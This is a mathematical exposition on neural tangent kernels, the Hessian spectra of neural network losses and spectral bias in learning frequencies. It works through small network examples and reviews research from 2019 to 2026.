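At a zero-error solution, each non-zero eigenvalue λ is both the second derivative of the loss as the neurons move along a unit eigenvector v and the rate at which a small error in the shape of Av decays. The decay rate is exact only for the linearised equation, which keeps H at its value at the solution.

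Different solutions can have different eigenvalues even if they compute the same function. For the tiny network, the only non-zero eigenvalue is S. It is 2 when all the neurons are at (1, 1), about 2.24 on the ellipse that training reaches when it starts from the unit circle, and 4.25 when all the neurons are at (2, ½). A small error of the same size therefore shrinks about twice as fast near (2, ½) as near (1, 1).

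The ordinary Hessian of a finite network has one row and column per parameter. Its eigenvalues are N times smaller than those of A*A, because the ordinary squared length of a movement sums the squares over the neurons instead of averaging them. The factor N in the step size also compensates for this.

### Three kernels

It is tempting to summarise all this by saying that the tangent kernel is the quadratic form of the loss at a solution. That is an abbreviation. The quadratic form takes a movement of the neurons, while H takes an error on the data. The kernel of the quadratic form comes from differentiating the neuron kernel once with respect to each neuron:

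(A*Av)(θ) = ∫ ∇θ∇θ′U(θ,θ′) v(θ′) ρ(dθ′).

For each pair of neurons, ∇θ∇θ′U(θ,θ′) is a D-by-D matrix. Its entries are products of the two neurons' partial derivatives, averaged over the data. H contains the same derivatives, but averages over neurons instead of inputs.

| Kernel | Arguments | What the operator acts on |
|---|---|---|
| U(θ,θ′) | two neurons | a change in how many neurons are at each position |
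| ∇θ∇θ′U(θ,θ′) | two neurons | a displacement of the neurons |
| H(x,x′) | two inputs | an error on the data |

The eigenvalues of U generally differ from those of the other two because U describes mixing distributions rather than moving neurons. Arbel and colleagues describe a mixing path in which a fraction e⁻ᵗ of the starting distribution remains at time t and the target distribution makes up the rest. Along this path the loss falls as exp(−2t) for any kernel, but gradient flow cannot follow it.

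Chizat and colleagues work out a case in which the difference is easy to calculate. Their particles move on a torus, and a number s ≥ 1 sets how smooth the kernel is. The eigenfunctions of the kernel, which corresponds to U, are waves, and a wave of frequency k has eigenvalue (2π|k|)^(−2s). But when the target distribution is uniform, a small excess of particles in the shape of this wave decays at the rate (2π|k|)^(2−2s) in the linearised flow.

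The eigenvalues of U alone don't predict training speed, because the decay rate of a wave is its eigenvalue times (2π|k|)², with one power of 2π|k| for each derivative in ∇θ∇θ′U. When s = 1, the eigenvalue for k = 10 is a hundred times smaller than for k = 1, yet both waves decay at rate 1. When s = 2, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10,000 and the rates by a factor of 100. The extra factor speeds up short waves the most because particles only have to travel a fraction of a wavelength to even out the excess.

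### How far the neurons must move to remove an error

The eigenvalues of H also determine the distance to a nearby solution. Suppose the network has a small residual u, and we look for the smallest movement v that removes it to first order, so that Av = u. If H has no zero eigenvalue, one such movement is v = A*H⁻¹u, since AA*H⁻¹u = u. Any other differs from it by some z with Az = 0. This difference is at right angles to v, because ⟨A*H⁻¹u,z⟩ = ⟨H⁻¹u,Az⟩ = 0, so adding it only makes the movement larger. The smallest average squared movement is therefore

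‖A*H⁻¹u‖² = ⟨H⁻¹u,HH⁻¹u⟩ = ⟨u,H⁻¹u⟩.

An error of size c in a mode with eigenvalue λ contributes c²/λ to the squared movement. In the earlier example of two similar inputs, the error (1, −1) has size 1 and eigenvalue 0.05, so the squared movement is 20 and the distance is about 4.5, which agrees with the distance found there.

For a smooth activation function and a small enough error, to leading order this distance is also the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, because the best v is the gradient of a function of θ. In a slow mode, neurons must move further than in a fast one to produce the same change in output, and gradient flow also drives them more weakly.

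With infinitely many inputs, H can have infinitely many eigenvalues. They add up to E[H(x,x)], so if that expectation is finite, they must approach zero. The sum of c²/λ over the modes is then infinite for some errors, so no finite movement removes those errors to first order. No single exponential rate then holds for every error.

### Two ReLU neurons

A network with two ReLU neurons and two-dimensional inputs has only six parameters, so it can be checked by hand. Suppose both output weights are 1 and the weight vectors are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (½, 0.866), which have length 1 and are 60° apart. The data are two inputs, x₁ = w₁ and x₂ = w₂. Each neuron outputs 1 on the input equal to its own weight vector and ½ on the other, so the network's output, the average of the two, is 0.75 on both inputs. If both targets are 0.75, this is a zero-error solution.

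All four values of w·x are positive, so the kink of the ReLU at zero plays no part. The gradient ∇σ(x;θ) consists of w·x, the derivative with respect to the output weight, followed by the two components of x. The kernel is an average over the two neurons:

H(x₁,x₁) = ½[(1·1 + 1) + (½·½ + 1)] = 1.625,
H(x₁,x₂) = ½[(1·½ + ½) + (½·1 + ½)] = 1.

By symmetry H(x₂,x₂) is also 1.625, so the kernel matrix is [[1.625, 1], [1, 1.625]]. The operator averages over the two inputs, which halves every entry. The operator's eigenvalues are 0.8125 + 0.5 = 1.3125 for equal errors of the same sign and 0.8125 − 0.5 = 0.3125 for equal errors of opposite sign. A small error falls to 1% of its initial size after about 3.5 time units in the same-sign case and 14.7 in the opposite-sign case.

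The Hessian has six rows and six columns. Multiplied by N = 2, it has the eigenvalues 1.3125 and 0.3125, followed by four zeros. Applying A* to the errors (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives the curved directions:

| Error pattern | Movement of neuron 1 | Movement of neuron 2 | Average squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.75, 0.433) | (0.75, 0.75, 0.433) | 1.3125 |
| (1, −1) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.433) | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.433) | 0.3125 |

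The first number in each movement is the change in the output weight. In the fast mode, both output weights grow and both weight vectors move towards x₁ + x₂. In the slow mode, the output weights change in opposite directions and both weight vectors move along x₁ − x₂. The last column equals the eigenvalue because ‖A*g‖² = ⟨g,Hg⟩ and both error patterns have mean square 1.

Suppose we want to raise both outputs by 0.1. To first order, this takes 0.1/1.3125 ≈ 0.076 times the first movement. With the new parameters, the network's outputs actually rise by 0.1033. The extra 0.0033 comes from the product of the change in each output weight and the change in its weight vector, a term the linear model leaves out.

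Two of the flat directions come from rescaling, one for each neuron. Multiplying a neuron's output weight by some factor and dividing its weight vector by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. In the other two directions, the change in one neuron's output cancels the change in the other's on both inputs. The nearby solutions therefore form a four-dimensional surface, and the gradient stays zero after a small move along it.

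Away from zero error, these directions may not be flat. If both targets are changed to 0.85, the residual is 0.1 on each input. Adding ε to both output weights and subtracting εw from each weight vector then changes the outputs to 0.75(1 − ε²), and the loss has a curvature of 0.075 per unit of squared movement in this direction. With targets of 0.65, the curvature is −0.075. The Gauss-Newton part is zero in both cases, and the residual part changes sign with the residual. The size of the residual part in a deep network must be measured.

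The example also shows how much training the weight vectors speeds up convergence. If we train only the output weights, the kernel matrix is [[0.625, 0.5], [0.5, 0.625]], and the two rates are 0.5625 and 0.0625. These rates do match the neuron kernel, because the features are fixed. Training the weight vectors as well adds 0.75 to the fast rate and 0.25 to the slow one, which makes the slow mode five times faster.

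### When the kernel keeps its initial value

The curvature calculation concerns the end of training, while the best-known results about the tangent kernel start from initialisation. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that the kernel of a randomly initialised network approaches a fixed function as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another. This function depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. The kernel also stays at this limit over any fixed training time if the activation function is smooth enough and the total size of the training signal stays bounded, as it does under squared loss. The hidden layers still learn, because although each neuron's activation changes less as the width grows, together these changes have a noticeable effect on the output.

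With a constant kernel, the residual equation has the same solution as in linear least squares, u(t) = exp(−Ht)u(0). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler also proved that for inputs on a sphere and any non-polynomial activation function, the limiting kernel of a network with at least one hidden layer is positive definite. Its matrix on a finite set of distinct inputs therefore has no zero eigenvalue, so training drives the error to zero.

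They tested the prediction on 512 MNIST digits. The three largest eigenvalues were about 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, and the first eigenfunction was almost constant. They chose a target that differed from the network's initial output only along the second eigenfunction. If the kernel stays fixed, the error should keep its shape and shrink at rate 0.00108, reaching 1% of its initial size after about 4,300 time units. Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones stayed closer to this prediction, while the narrow ones converged faster than predicted. Kernel growth may explain the difference. In a separate experiment with four-layer networks, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000.

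Mei and colleagues obtained the constant kernel from the mean-field equations in their 2019 paper. They multiply the output of the network by a scale α:

f(x) = α ∫ σ(x;θ) ρ(dθ).

When α is large, a tiny movement of the neurons can correct the output. The scale multiplies both the output's response and the neurons' speed by α, so Mei and colleagues shorten the unit of time by a factor of α². In these units the residual still obeys du/dt = −Hu, with the same formula for H, but each neuron moves at a speed proportional to 1/α. The wide networks of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler with one hidden layer correspond to α = √N. Mei and colleagues instead let N go to infinity first and α afterwards, which lets them follow the transition between the two kinds of training.

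Their theorem compares the true residual with the residual under the initial kernel. By time t, the neurons have moved a distance of at most order √D·t/α, where D is the number of parameters per neuron. The kernel changes by at most about D times this distance, and the effect on the residual builds up over time. The final bound on the difference is therefore of order

D^(3/2) t²/α.

The result requires a bounded activation function with sufficiently smooth averages over the data. The initial loss must also stay bounded as α grows, which is true if the initial output weights are independent of the input weights and average to nearly zero. When the output weights are trained too, the bound gains a factor that approaches 1 for large α.

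For any fixed training time, the difference vanishes as α grows. If the initial kernel has no zero eigenvalue, the loss in this limit goes to zero as training continues. The order of the two limits matters, because at a fixed α the bound grows with t² and eventually becomes too large to be useful. Some later results hold for all times. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) considers convex losses with a penalty that pulls the parameters towards their initial values. For networks of width n, it proves that, with high probability over the initial weights, the output stays within a constant times (log n)^c/√n of the linearised network's output at every time. With α = √n, this bound is again of order 1/α, apart from the logarithmic factor.

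*A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* avoids the growth with time by a different argument, which also allows for noise and weight decay. The kernel matrix stays positive definite as long as the distribution of neurons remains within a certain Wasserstein distance of its starting point. During that period the loss falls exponentially, so the neurons soon slow down. The total distance they travel is smaller than the permitted distance, so the kernel matrix stays positive definite throughout training.

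Mei and colleagues disagree with Dou and Liang, who had attributed the difference between kernel and mean-field training to the initial output weights. Mei and colleagues show that, with a suitable scaling, a single network can go through both regimes. It behaves like a kernel method at the start, and the movement of the neurons matters only on a longer time scale.

The tiny network doesn't satisfy the assumptions of their theorem, but it shows the same transition. If its neurons start on the unit circle, the tangent-kernel eigenvalue is 1 at the start for every α and √(1 + 4/α²) at the solution. With α = 1, the eigenvalue rises to 2.24 and the circle becomes a long ellipse. With α = 10, the eigenvalue rises only to 1.02, and the ellipse has half-axes of about 1.10 and 0.91.

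The formula for H thus has two uses. H at the initial distribution ρ₀ predicts the whole of training if α is large enough, and otherwise only the very beginning. H at the distribution where training ends gives the curvature there and describes how the last small errors decay, even if the neurons have moved far. For the tiny network with α = 1, the initial kernel would predict a final rate of 1, less than half the true value.

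## 2019 to 2026: how much of a deep network's curvature the kernel explains

The Hessian of a deep network's loss, like that of the mean-field loss, is the sum of a Gauss-Newton part and a residual part. Until the errors on the data vanish, the kernel describes the curvature well only if the residual part is small or acts in different directions from the Gauss-Newton part. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) calculated both parts for very wide networks in *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training*.

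### Two parts in different directions

Jacot and colleagues write I for the Gauss-Newton part and S for the residual part. For the squared loss on n data points,

I = JᵀJ/n,
S = −(u₁∇²f(x₁) + … + uₙ∇²f(xₙ))/n,

where ∇²f(xᵢ) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output on xᵢ with respect to all the parameters. Their theorem concerns moments. The k-th moment of a matrix is the sum of the k-th powers of its eigenvalues, which equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of its k-th power. In the fixed-kernel regime, as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another,

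Tr((I + S)ᵏ) ≈ Tr(Iᵏ) + Tr(Sᵏ) for every k.

This holds for any two matrices when k = 1, but it generally fails for larger k because (I + S)ᵏ also contains products of I and S. Jacot and colleagues prove that the product IS vanishes in the limit, at initialisation and throughout any fixed training time.

When the product of two symmetric matrices is zero, each matrix is zero in the directions where the other acts, so the non-zero eigenvalues of their sum are those of both matrices combined. Suppose, for example, that the only non-zero eigenvalue of I is 3 and that of S is −1. If their eigenvectors are orthogonal, the sum has non-zero eigenvalues 3 and −1, and its second moment is 10. If they share the same eigenvector, the sum has only one non-zero eigenvalue, 2, and its second moment is 4.

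The theorem also gives the size of S. As the network widens, the second moment of S approaches a finite number that depends on the residual, while all higher moments vanish. This is possible because S gains more and more eigenvalues, each of which shrinks. In the tiny network, if the output has the scale α = √N and the N neurons start evenly spread around the unit circle, I has one non-zero eigenvalue, 1, while S has N eigenvalues of 1/√N and N of −1/√N. The squares of the eigenvalues of S add up to 2 at any width, but their fourth powers add up to only 2/N. With 10,000 neurons, every eigenvalue of S has size 0.01, and the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian is 1.0001.

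In the fixed-kernel regime, the Hessian's large eigenvalues are those of the kernel from the first step of training. Under squared loss they stay constant, while the second moment of S, which is quadratic in the residual, shrinks as the network fits the data.

### The test on small images

To check the predictions, Jacot and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons each, about 26 million parameters in all, on 256 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They used a smoothed ReLU and a normalised version of it, and computed the first four moments of the Hessian during training, averaged over 250 trials. The averages closely matched the predictions for both activation functions. S affected only the first two moments, and only at the beginning of training.

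In a second experiment, with 1,000 neurons per layer, they computed the curvature of I and S along the first 20 eigenvectors of each. The curvature of one part was small wherever the curvature of the other was large.

The third and fourth moments mostly test the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0.01 contributes a hundred million times less to the fourth moment than an eigenvalue of 1, but it may determine how long the last errors take to disappear. For such small eigenvalues, the evidence comes from the exact identity at a zero-error solution rather than from this experiment.

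### Mean-field scaling

Dividing the output by another √N and multiplying the step by N turns the fixed-kernel scaling into the mean-field scaling. The Hessian term I contains products of two first derivatives of the output, so the division makes it N times smaller. The term S contains only one factor of the output's second derivatives, so it becomes √N times smaller. The larger step has the same effect as multiplying the whole Hessian by N, so after both changes I keeps its original size and S is √N times larger.

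The second moment of S therefore grows in proportion to the width and dominates that of I at the start of training. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may characterise feature learning. Their calculation covers only initialisation, and it assumes that the theorem still holds when the layers widen together.

In a network with one hidden layer, the mean-field loss explains this growth. The residual part of its curvature is the average of vᵀ∇²Ψv over the neurons, so S consists of one small block for each neuron. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) splits the Hessian of a finite network in the same way, with a non-convex part built neuron by neuron. Each added neuron gives S another D eigenvalues of about the same size, while the matrix I has at most n non-zero eigenvalues. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of S therefore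 grows with the width, though its largest eigenvalue need not.

For the tiny network with α = 1, S starts with N eigenvalues of 1 and N of −1, while I starts with a single eigenvalue of 1. Because the two parts overlap, the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian is 1.62, which is not an eigenvalue of either part. About half of all directions curve downwards. As training brings m to 1, every eigenvalue of S shrinks to zero, leaving only the kernel's eigenvalue, which is then 2.24. The kernel therefore describes the curvature poorly early in feature-learning training, but exactly at a zero-error solution.

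S can be large in total without determining the direction of greatest curvature. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, measured the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the kernel at different widths, under both scalings. They conclude that the largest kernel eigenvalue mainly drives the growth of the largest Hessian eigenvalue during training. The kernel can therefore be informative about this one Hessian eigenvalue well before the network fits its data.

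S may matter more in other directions. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the Hessian during gradient descent and isolates its block-diagonal part, which is built from the slope of the loss and the second derivatives of the output. Most eigenvalues form a bulk whose distribution generalises the Marchenko-Pastur law for covariance matrices of random data. The paper's working hypothesis is that the network learns the easy directions in the data first, and starts to learn the hard ones after a sudden change in this spectrum. If that change occurs in S, the kernel alone would not show it.

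### Noisy labels and weight penalties

A network may still have errors after training because it does not fit the noise in the labels. Suppose the same input occurs twice, with labels 1.2 and 0.8, and the network outputs 1. The residuals 0.2 and −0.2 multiply the same matrix of second derivatives, so their contributions to S cancel. With independent noise on n different inputs, the cancellation is only approximate. For fixed parameters, a typical entry of S is then on the order of the noise's standard deviation divided by √n.

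The cancellation is exact over the whole data distribution. Arjevani (2026) uses a general form of this fact in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*. If the network reproduces the true distribution of labels for every input, the Hessian of the expected loss equals its Gauss-Newton part, even though the loss is not zero. Statisticians call such a model well specified.

A penalty on large weights adds curvature of its own and also pulls the network away from a perfect fit, which leaves a residual. When the penalty ½β(a² + b²), averaged over the neurons, is added to the tiny network's loss with β = 0.1, one minimiser has every neuron at (0.949, 0.949), where m = 0.9 and the residual is 0.1x. The kernel's only non-zero eigenvalue there is 1.8. But the Hessian, again multiplied by N, also has N eigenvalues of 0.2, one for each neuron, along the direction in which a rises and b falls by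 the same amount. Half of this curvature comes from the penalty and half from S. Without the penalty, the same directions at (1, 1) are flat.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) derives the Hessian spectrum at critical points of deep linear networks with a weight penalty of strength β. These networks have several layers of weights but no activation function. Some of the eigenvalues equal 2β, so they depend only on the penalty. Curvature outside the kernel also helps hold neurons in place at penalised solutions made of a few neurons.

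### Cross-entropy

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the network converts its output f into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) of one of them. Each data point then enters the Gauss-Newton part with the weight p(1 − p), the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The weight is ¼ at p = ½ and only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Jacot and colleagues print a formula that peaks at ⅓ because of an algebraic error. The non-zero eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton part are those of the weighted kernel, so they change as p changes during training, even if the kernel does not.

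For an example with label 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the output has size 1 − p, which shrinks at the same rate as the weight p(1 − p) as p approaches 1. Under cross-entropy, both S and I therefore vanish as the fit becomes perfect, whereas under squared loss only S does. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) proves that, for smooth nonlinear networks, the trace of the Hessian and an upper bound on its largest eigenvalue go to zero as the output errors do.

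Some networks show sudden spikes in the loss after they have fitted all their data, even though vanishing curvature should make late training stable. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced these spikes to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the output for the correct class exceeds the others by about 16, the computed gradient for that class is exactly zero, while the gradients for the wrong classes are not. This imbalance makes the weights grow until training becomes unstable. Calculating the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes.

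There is also no finite minimiser if the network can separate the classes perfectly, because p reaches 0 or 1 only as the output goes to infinity. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) show that the kernel must therefore eventually leave its positive definite limit at any finite width. If it stayed close to that limit forever, its smallest eigenvalue on the data would stay above some positive constant. The parameters would then diverge, which is incompatible with a kernel that stays near its limit. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues also covers cross-entropy, but it does not conflict with this result because it concerns a fixed training time.

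Softer targets restore a finite solution. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* proves that wide networks stay in the fixed-kernel regime without any penalty if every target gives positive probability to every class, as in label smoothing. With two classes and target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a perfect fit needs outputs of only 2.2 and −2.2. At that fit, the slope of the loss is zero and every data point has weight 0.09, so the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are exactly 0.09 times those of the kernel. A small error in the outputs decays at these reduced rates.

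### Measured spectra

Researchers measured Hessian spectra before they had a theory of them. Arjevani reviews early observations by Sagun and colleagues, who in 2016 and 2018 studied networks small enough for precise computation, trained on MNIST and on mixtures of Gaussian clusters. They found many eigenvalues near zero and a few large outliers, roughly one for each class. Ghorbani and colleagues reported similar features across many architectures and data sets in 2019, and Papyan also found them in the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian.

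Sagun and colleagues attributed some of the zero eigenvalues to the flat directions that the matrix I must have when there are more parameters than data points. Arjevani objects that the bulk persists even with far more data points than parameters, and that the Hessian can have many flat directions even where S is not negligible.

Measurements of S in ReLU networks also miss the curvature from the ReLU's kink, because software that differentiates a ReLU twice returns zero on both sides of the kink. Arjevani gives the example of a neuron with output max(x − w, 0), where x has a standard normal distribution. The second derivative of the average output with respect to w is 0.40 at w = 0, but the average of the computed second derivatives is zero. The missing term does not matter at a zero-error solution, where it is multiplied by a residual of zero.

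### Deep linear networks

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) derives the spectrum of deep linear networks from the kernel matrix, so its formulas describe I. If a network has two layers and its inputs have variance 1 in every direction, each non-zero eigenvalue is σᵢ² + τⱼ², where σᵢ and τⱼ are singular values of the two weight matrices (the factors by which they stretch vectors along their principal directions). The average of a² + b² in the tiny network is the simplest case. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour images), the formula approximated the largest Hessian eigenvalues increasingly well as training progressed, as expected if S shrinks with the loss.

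At a zero-error solution, the labels also affect the curvature. If all layers have the same non-zero singular values, the inputs have variance 1 and each class has its own output, the largest eigenvalue is d·pᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of layers and p is the dth root of the largest class's share of the data. With two layers, this is 0.63 for ten equal classes and 1.41 when one class makes up half of the data. The eigenvalue also increased with class imbalance in a tanh network whose layers did not start balanced, but this pattern did not hold when Singh and colleagues used the raw inputs. The effect of the labels is therefore easy to see only when the inputs have no strong pattern of their own.

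Depth can separate the eigenvalues even when the data have no preferred direction. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies deep linear networks with such data and balanced initial weights. When all the relevant singular values start equal, the non-zero eigenvalues form two clusters whose ratio approaches the number of layers. Every layer contributes to the curvature in the upper cluster's directions, but only one layer does in the lower cluster's. In a three-layer network, the 16 eigenvalues in the upper cluster were about 3 times as large as the 72 in the lower one. The ratio also followed the depth in tanh networks with two to seven layers.

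This structure also lies in I. Deng and colleagues prove that S decays exponentially during training and use this to extend the result to the full Hessian. But the eigenvalues in their lower cluster are a fixed fraction of the largest ones, so this cluster is not the bulk near zero that Sagun and colleagues measured.

### Symmetry and the bulk near zero

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trace the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues to symmetries. In a linear network, multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in those directions. A ReLU preserves only the rescaling of single neurons and weakly breaks the other symmetries, which gives their directions a small curvature. Kühn and Rosenow tracked the eigenvalues of a two-layer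 network as they gradually changed its activation function from linear to ReLU. Almost all the eigenvalues that started at zero rose in proportion to the square of the change, while the rescaling directions stayed flat.

Kühn and Rosenow also trained a ReLU network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy loss. After they rescaled the inputs so that 100 directions carried most of the variance, the linear comparison predicted 900 directions of high curvature. The 900 leading eigenvectors of the measured Hessian had almost no overlap with the symmetry directions, apart from nine outliers, which they attribute to the network's non-zero average gradient. The first 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95% of the predicted high-curvature space, so the remaining 400,000 or so must lie almost entirely along the approximate symmetries.

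The measurement concerns the full Hessian, but the argument is strongest for I. An exact symmetry of the output gives a zero direction of I at any parameters, but a zero direction of the full Hessian only where the gradient of the loss is zero. The rescaling of the two ReLU neurons is an example. Only broken symmetries can correspond to errors that shrink slowly, and counting eigenvalues near zero does not distinguish them from exact symmetries.

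Arjevani also starts from symmetry but works with the Hessian directly. He compares a trained network with a nearby, more symmetric setting, such as one with fewer offsets or with cluster centres at right angles. In the symmetric setting, the symmetries of the network and the data together force many eigenvalues to be equal. In the original setting, these eigenvalues split. For a mixture of k Gaussian clusters, one eigenvalue of multiplicity k − 1 splits into k − 1 separate outliers, which would explain why the number of outliers follows the number of classes.

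Arjevani finds that the exact symmetries of a ReLU network's weights usually account for only a vanishing fraction of the flat directions. This is compatible with Kühn and Rosenow's result, because their directions are mostly symmetries of the linear comparison network and only approximate symmetries of the ReLU network. Arjevani's analysis also applies beyond I. In one regression problem with d inputs and two hidden layers of d neurons each, the Hessian has at least d(d − 1) flat directions at almost every point where the second layer's weights and offsets are positive, whether or not the gradient is zero.

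## 2019 to 2026: which parts of an error are learned first

In the fixed-kernel regime, the tangent kernel's eigenfunctions stay the same during training, and each mode of the error decays at the rate given by its eigenvalue, as in linear least squares. The part of the error that a network learns first therefore depends on the shapes of the eigenfunctions. When the data cover a circle or a sphere evenly, symmetry alone determines these shapes.

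### Waves on a circle

Let the input be a point on the unit circle, x = (cos φ, sin φ), with every angle φ equally likely. Take a very wide two-layer ReLU network whose input and output weights start as independent standard normal numbers and whose offsets start at zero. Gradient flow trains all of them. The initial weights have no preferred direction, so rotating both inputs by the same angle leaves the kernel unchanged. It depends only on the angle δ between the inputs, and we can write it as κ(δ). Applying H to the wave cos kφ gives an average over δ:

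E[κ(δ) cos(kφ + kδ)] = cos kφ · E[κ(δ) cos kδ] − sin kφ · E[κ(δ) sin kδ].

The last average is zero, because κ has the same value at δ and −δ. So cos kφ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λₖ = E[κ(δ) cos kδ], and the same argument works for sin kφ. These eigenfunctions are the Fourier modes, and any reasonable function on the circle is a sum of them.

Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a master's thesis, calculates the kernel of this network for δ between 0 and π,

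κ(δ) = [sin δ + 2(π − δ) cos δ + (π − δ)] / 2π,

and its eigenvalues. They are λ₀ = 1/4 + 3/π² and λ₁ = 1/4 + 1/π², followed by (k² + 3)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k and 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards.

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Time to fall to 1% | Eigenvalue without offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.554 | 8.3 | 0.304 |
| 1 | 0.351 | 13.1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.0788 | 58 | 0.0788 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 409 | 0 |
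| 4 | 0.0086 | 538 | 0.0086 |
| 8 | 0.0017 | 2,690 | 0.0017 |

At high frequencies the eigenvalues approach 1/(π²k²). If they were exactly proportional to 1/k², the cos 8φ part of a target would take 8² = 64 times as long to learn as the cos φ part. In this network it takes about 205 times as long, because λ₁ is larger than 1/k² scaling would give. The scaling is more accurate between higher frequencies. From k = 4 to k = 8 the learning time grows by a factor of 5.0, compared with 4 under exact 1/k² scaling.

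The power of k comes from a corner in κ at δ = 0. The derivative of the ReLU jumps at its kink, and two inputs a small angle δ apart lie on opposite sides of the kink for a fraction δ/π of the neurons. In those neurons, a correction to the input weights for one input does not carry over to the other. The kernel therefore falls linearly on both sides of δ = 0, and the Fourier coefficients of a function with such a corner shrink as 1/k². A smooth activation function such as tanh gives a kernel without corners, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k, so high frequencies take even longer to learn.

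### Why odd frequencies need offsets

Without trained offsets, the last term of κ, π − δ, disappears. The kernel then has a second corner at δ = π, as sharp as the one at δ = 0. The contributions of the two corners add at even frequencies and cancel at odd ones, so the eigenvalues for k = 3, 5, 7 and so on are exactly zero.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, found this gap in a model that earlier convergence proofs had used. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network without offsets cannot represent the missing frequencies. On the circle, each neuron's input z = w·x is a wave of frequency 1, and the ReLU turns it into z/2 + |z|/2. Since |z| repeats every half-turn, it contains only even frequencies, so no combination of these neurons contains cos 3φ.

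A finite data set can hide the problem. Basri and colleagues fitted 2,000 such neurons to 51 points on cos 3φ by optimising only the output weights. The fitted curve passed through every point but swung wildly between them, because it was made of even frequencies. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that the limiting kernel has no zero eigenvalue on a sphere, but their networks have offsets, so the two results do not conflict.

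### Spheres and the number of inputs

On a sphere, the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials in the coordinates of x. Their degree k acts as the frequency, and all harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue. For inputs with d coordinates, the eigenvalues of a ReLU network with offsets fall as k⁻ᵈ once k is much larger than d. On an ordinary sphere, where d = 3, doubling the frequency in this range makes learning about eight times slower.

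In high dimensions even low-degree errors shrink slowly, because each degree has so many harmonics. With 100 coordinates there are 5,049 independent harmonics of degree 2. The eigenvalues add up to H(x,x), which is 1.5 for the network above, so each eigenvalue of degree 2 is at most 0.0003. A degree-2 error therefore needs at least 15,500 time units to fall to 1% of its initial size. In general there are about dᵏ/k! harmonics of degree k, which limits their eigenvalues to the order of d⁻ᵏ. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) give a lower bound of order d⁻ᵏ⁺¹ for this case, but the count shows that this is too large by a factor of d. They also point out that n examples cannot determine more than n independent components of a target, so a degree-2 target in 100 coordinates with no further structure needs thousands of examples.

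### Measured learning times

Spectral bias is the tendency to learn low frequencies first, and the name comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). The paper shows that, for a target with a single frequency k, the error changes at a rate of at most a constant times 1/k. The factor 1/k reflects how weakly the parameters affect a high-frequency output. The kernel contains this factor twice, once when the error moves the parameters and again when the parameters change the output, which gives 1/k² on the circle.

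To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on targets with a single frequency k and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. They estimated how this number grew with k.

| Network | Inputs | Predicted growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 4,000 neurons, no offsets, even k | circle | k² | k^2.15 |
| Two layers, 4,000 neurons, offsets | circle | k² | k^1.94 |
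| Five hidden layers of 256 neurons | circle | k² | k^1.94 |
| Ten hidden layers of 256 neurons, with skip connections | circle | k² | k^2.11 |
| Two layers, 16,000 neurons, offsets | sphere | k³ | k^2.87 |
| Ten hidden layers of 256 neurons, with skip connections | sphere | k³ | k^3.13 |

These measurements test the growth with k but not the absolute speed, because the predicted curves contained a constant fitted to the data. The deep networks are more surprising, since 256 neurons per layer is far below the widths the proofs require. With cross-entropy, which the theory did not cover, the exponent on the circle was 2.34.

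Cao and colleagues trained 4,096 ReLU neurons on 1,000 inputs from a sphere in ten dimensions, with a target made of harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The error disappeared in order of degree, lowest first, even when they gave the higher degrees larger coefficients. The order also held in cases where the harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions, so the formulas don't strictly apply. In these cases, three quarters of the inputs came from one half of the sphere, or the inputs came from stretched or clustered Gaussian distributions.

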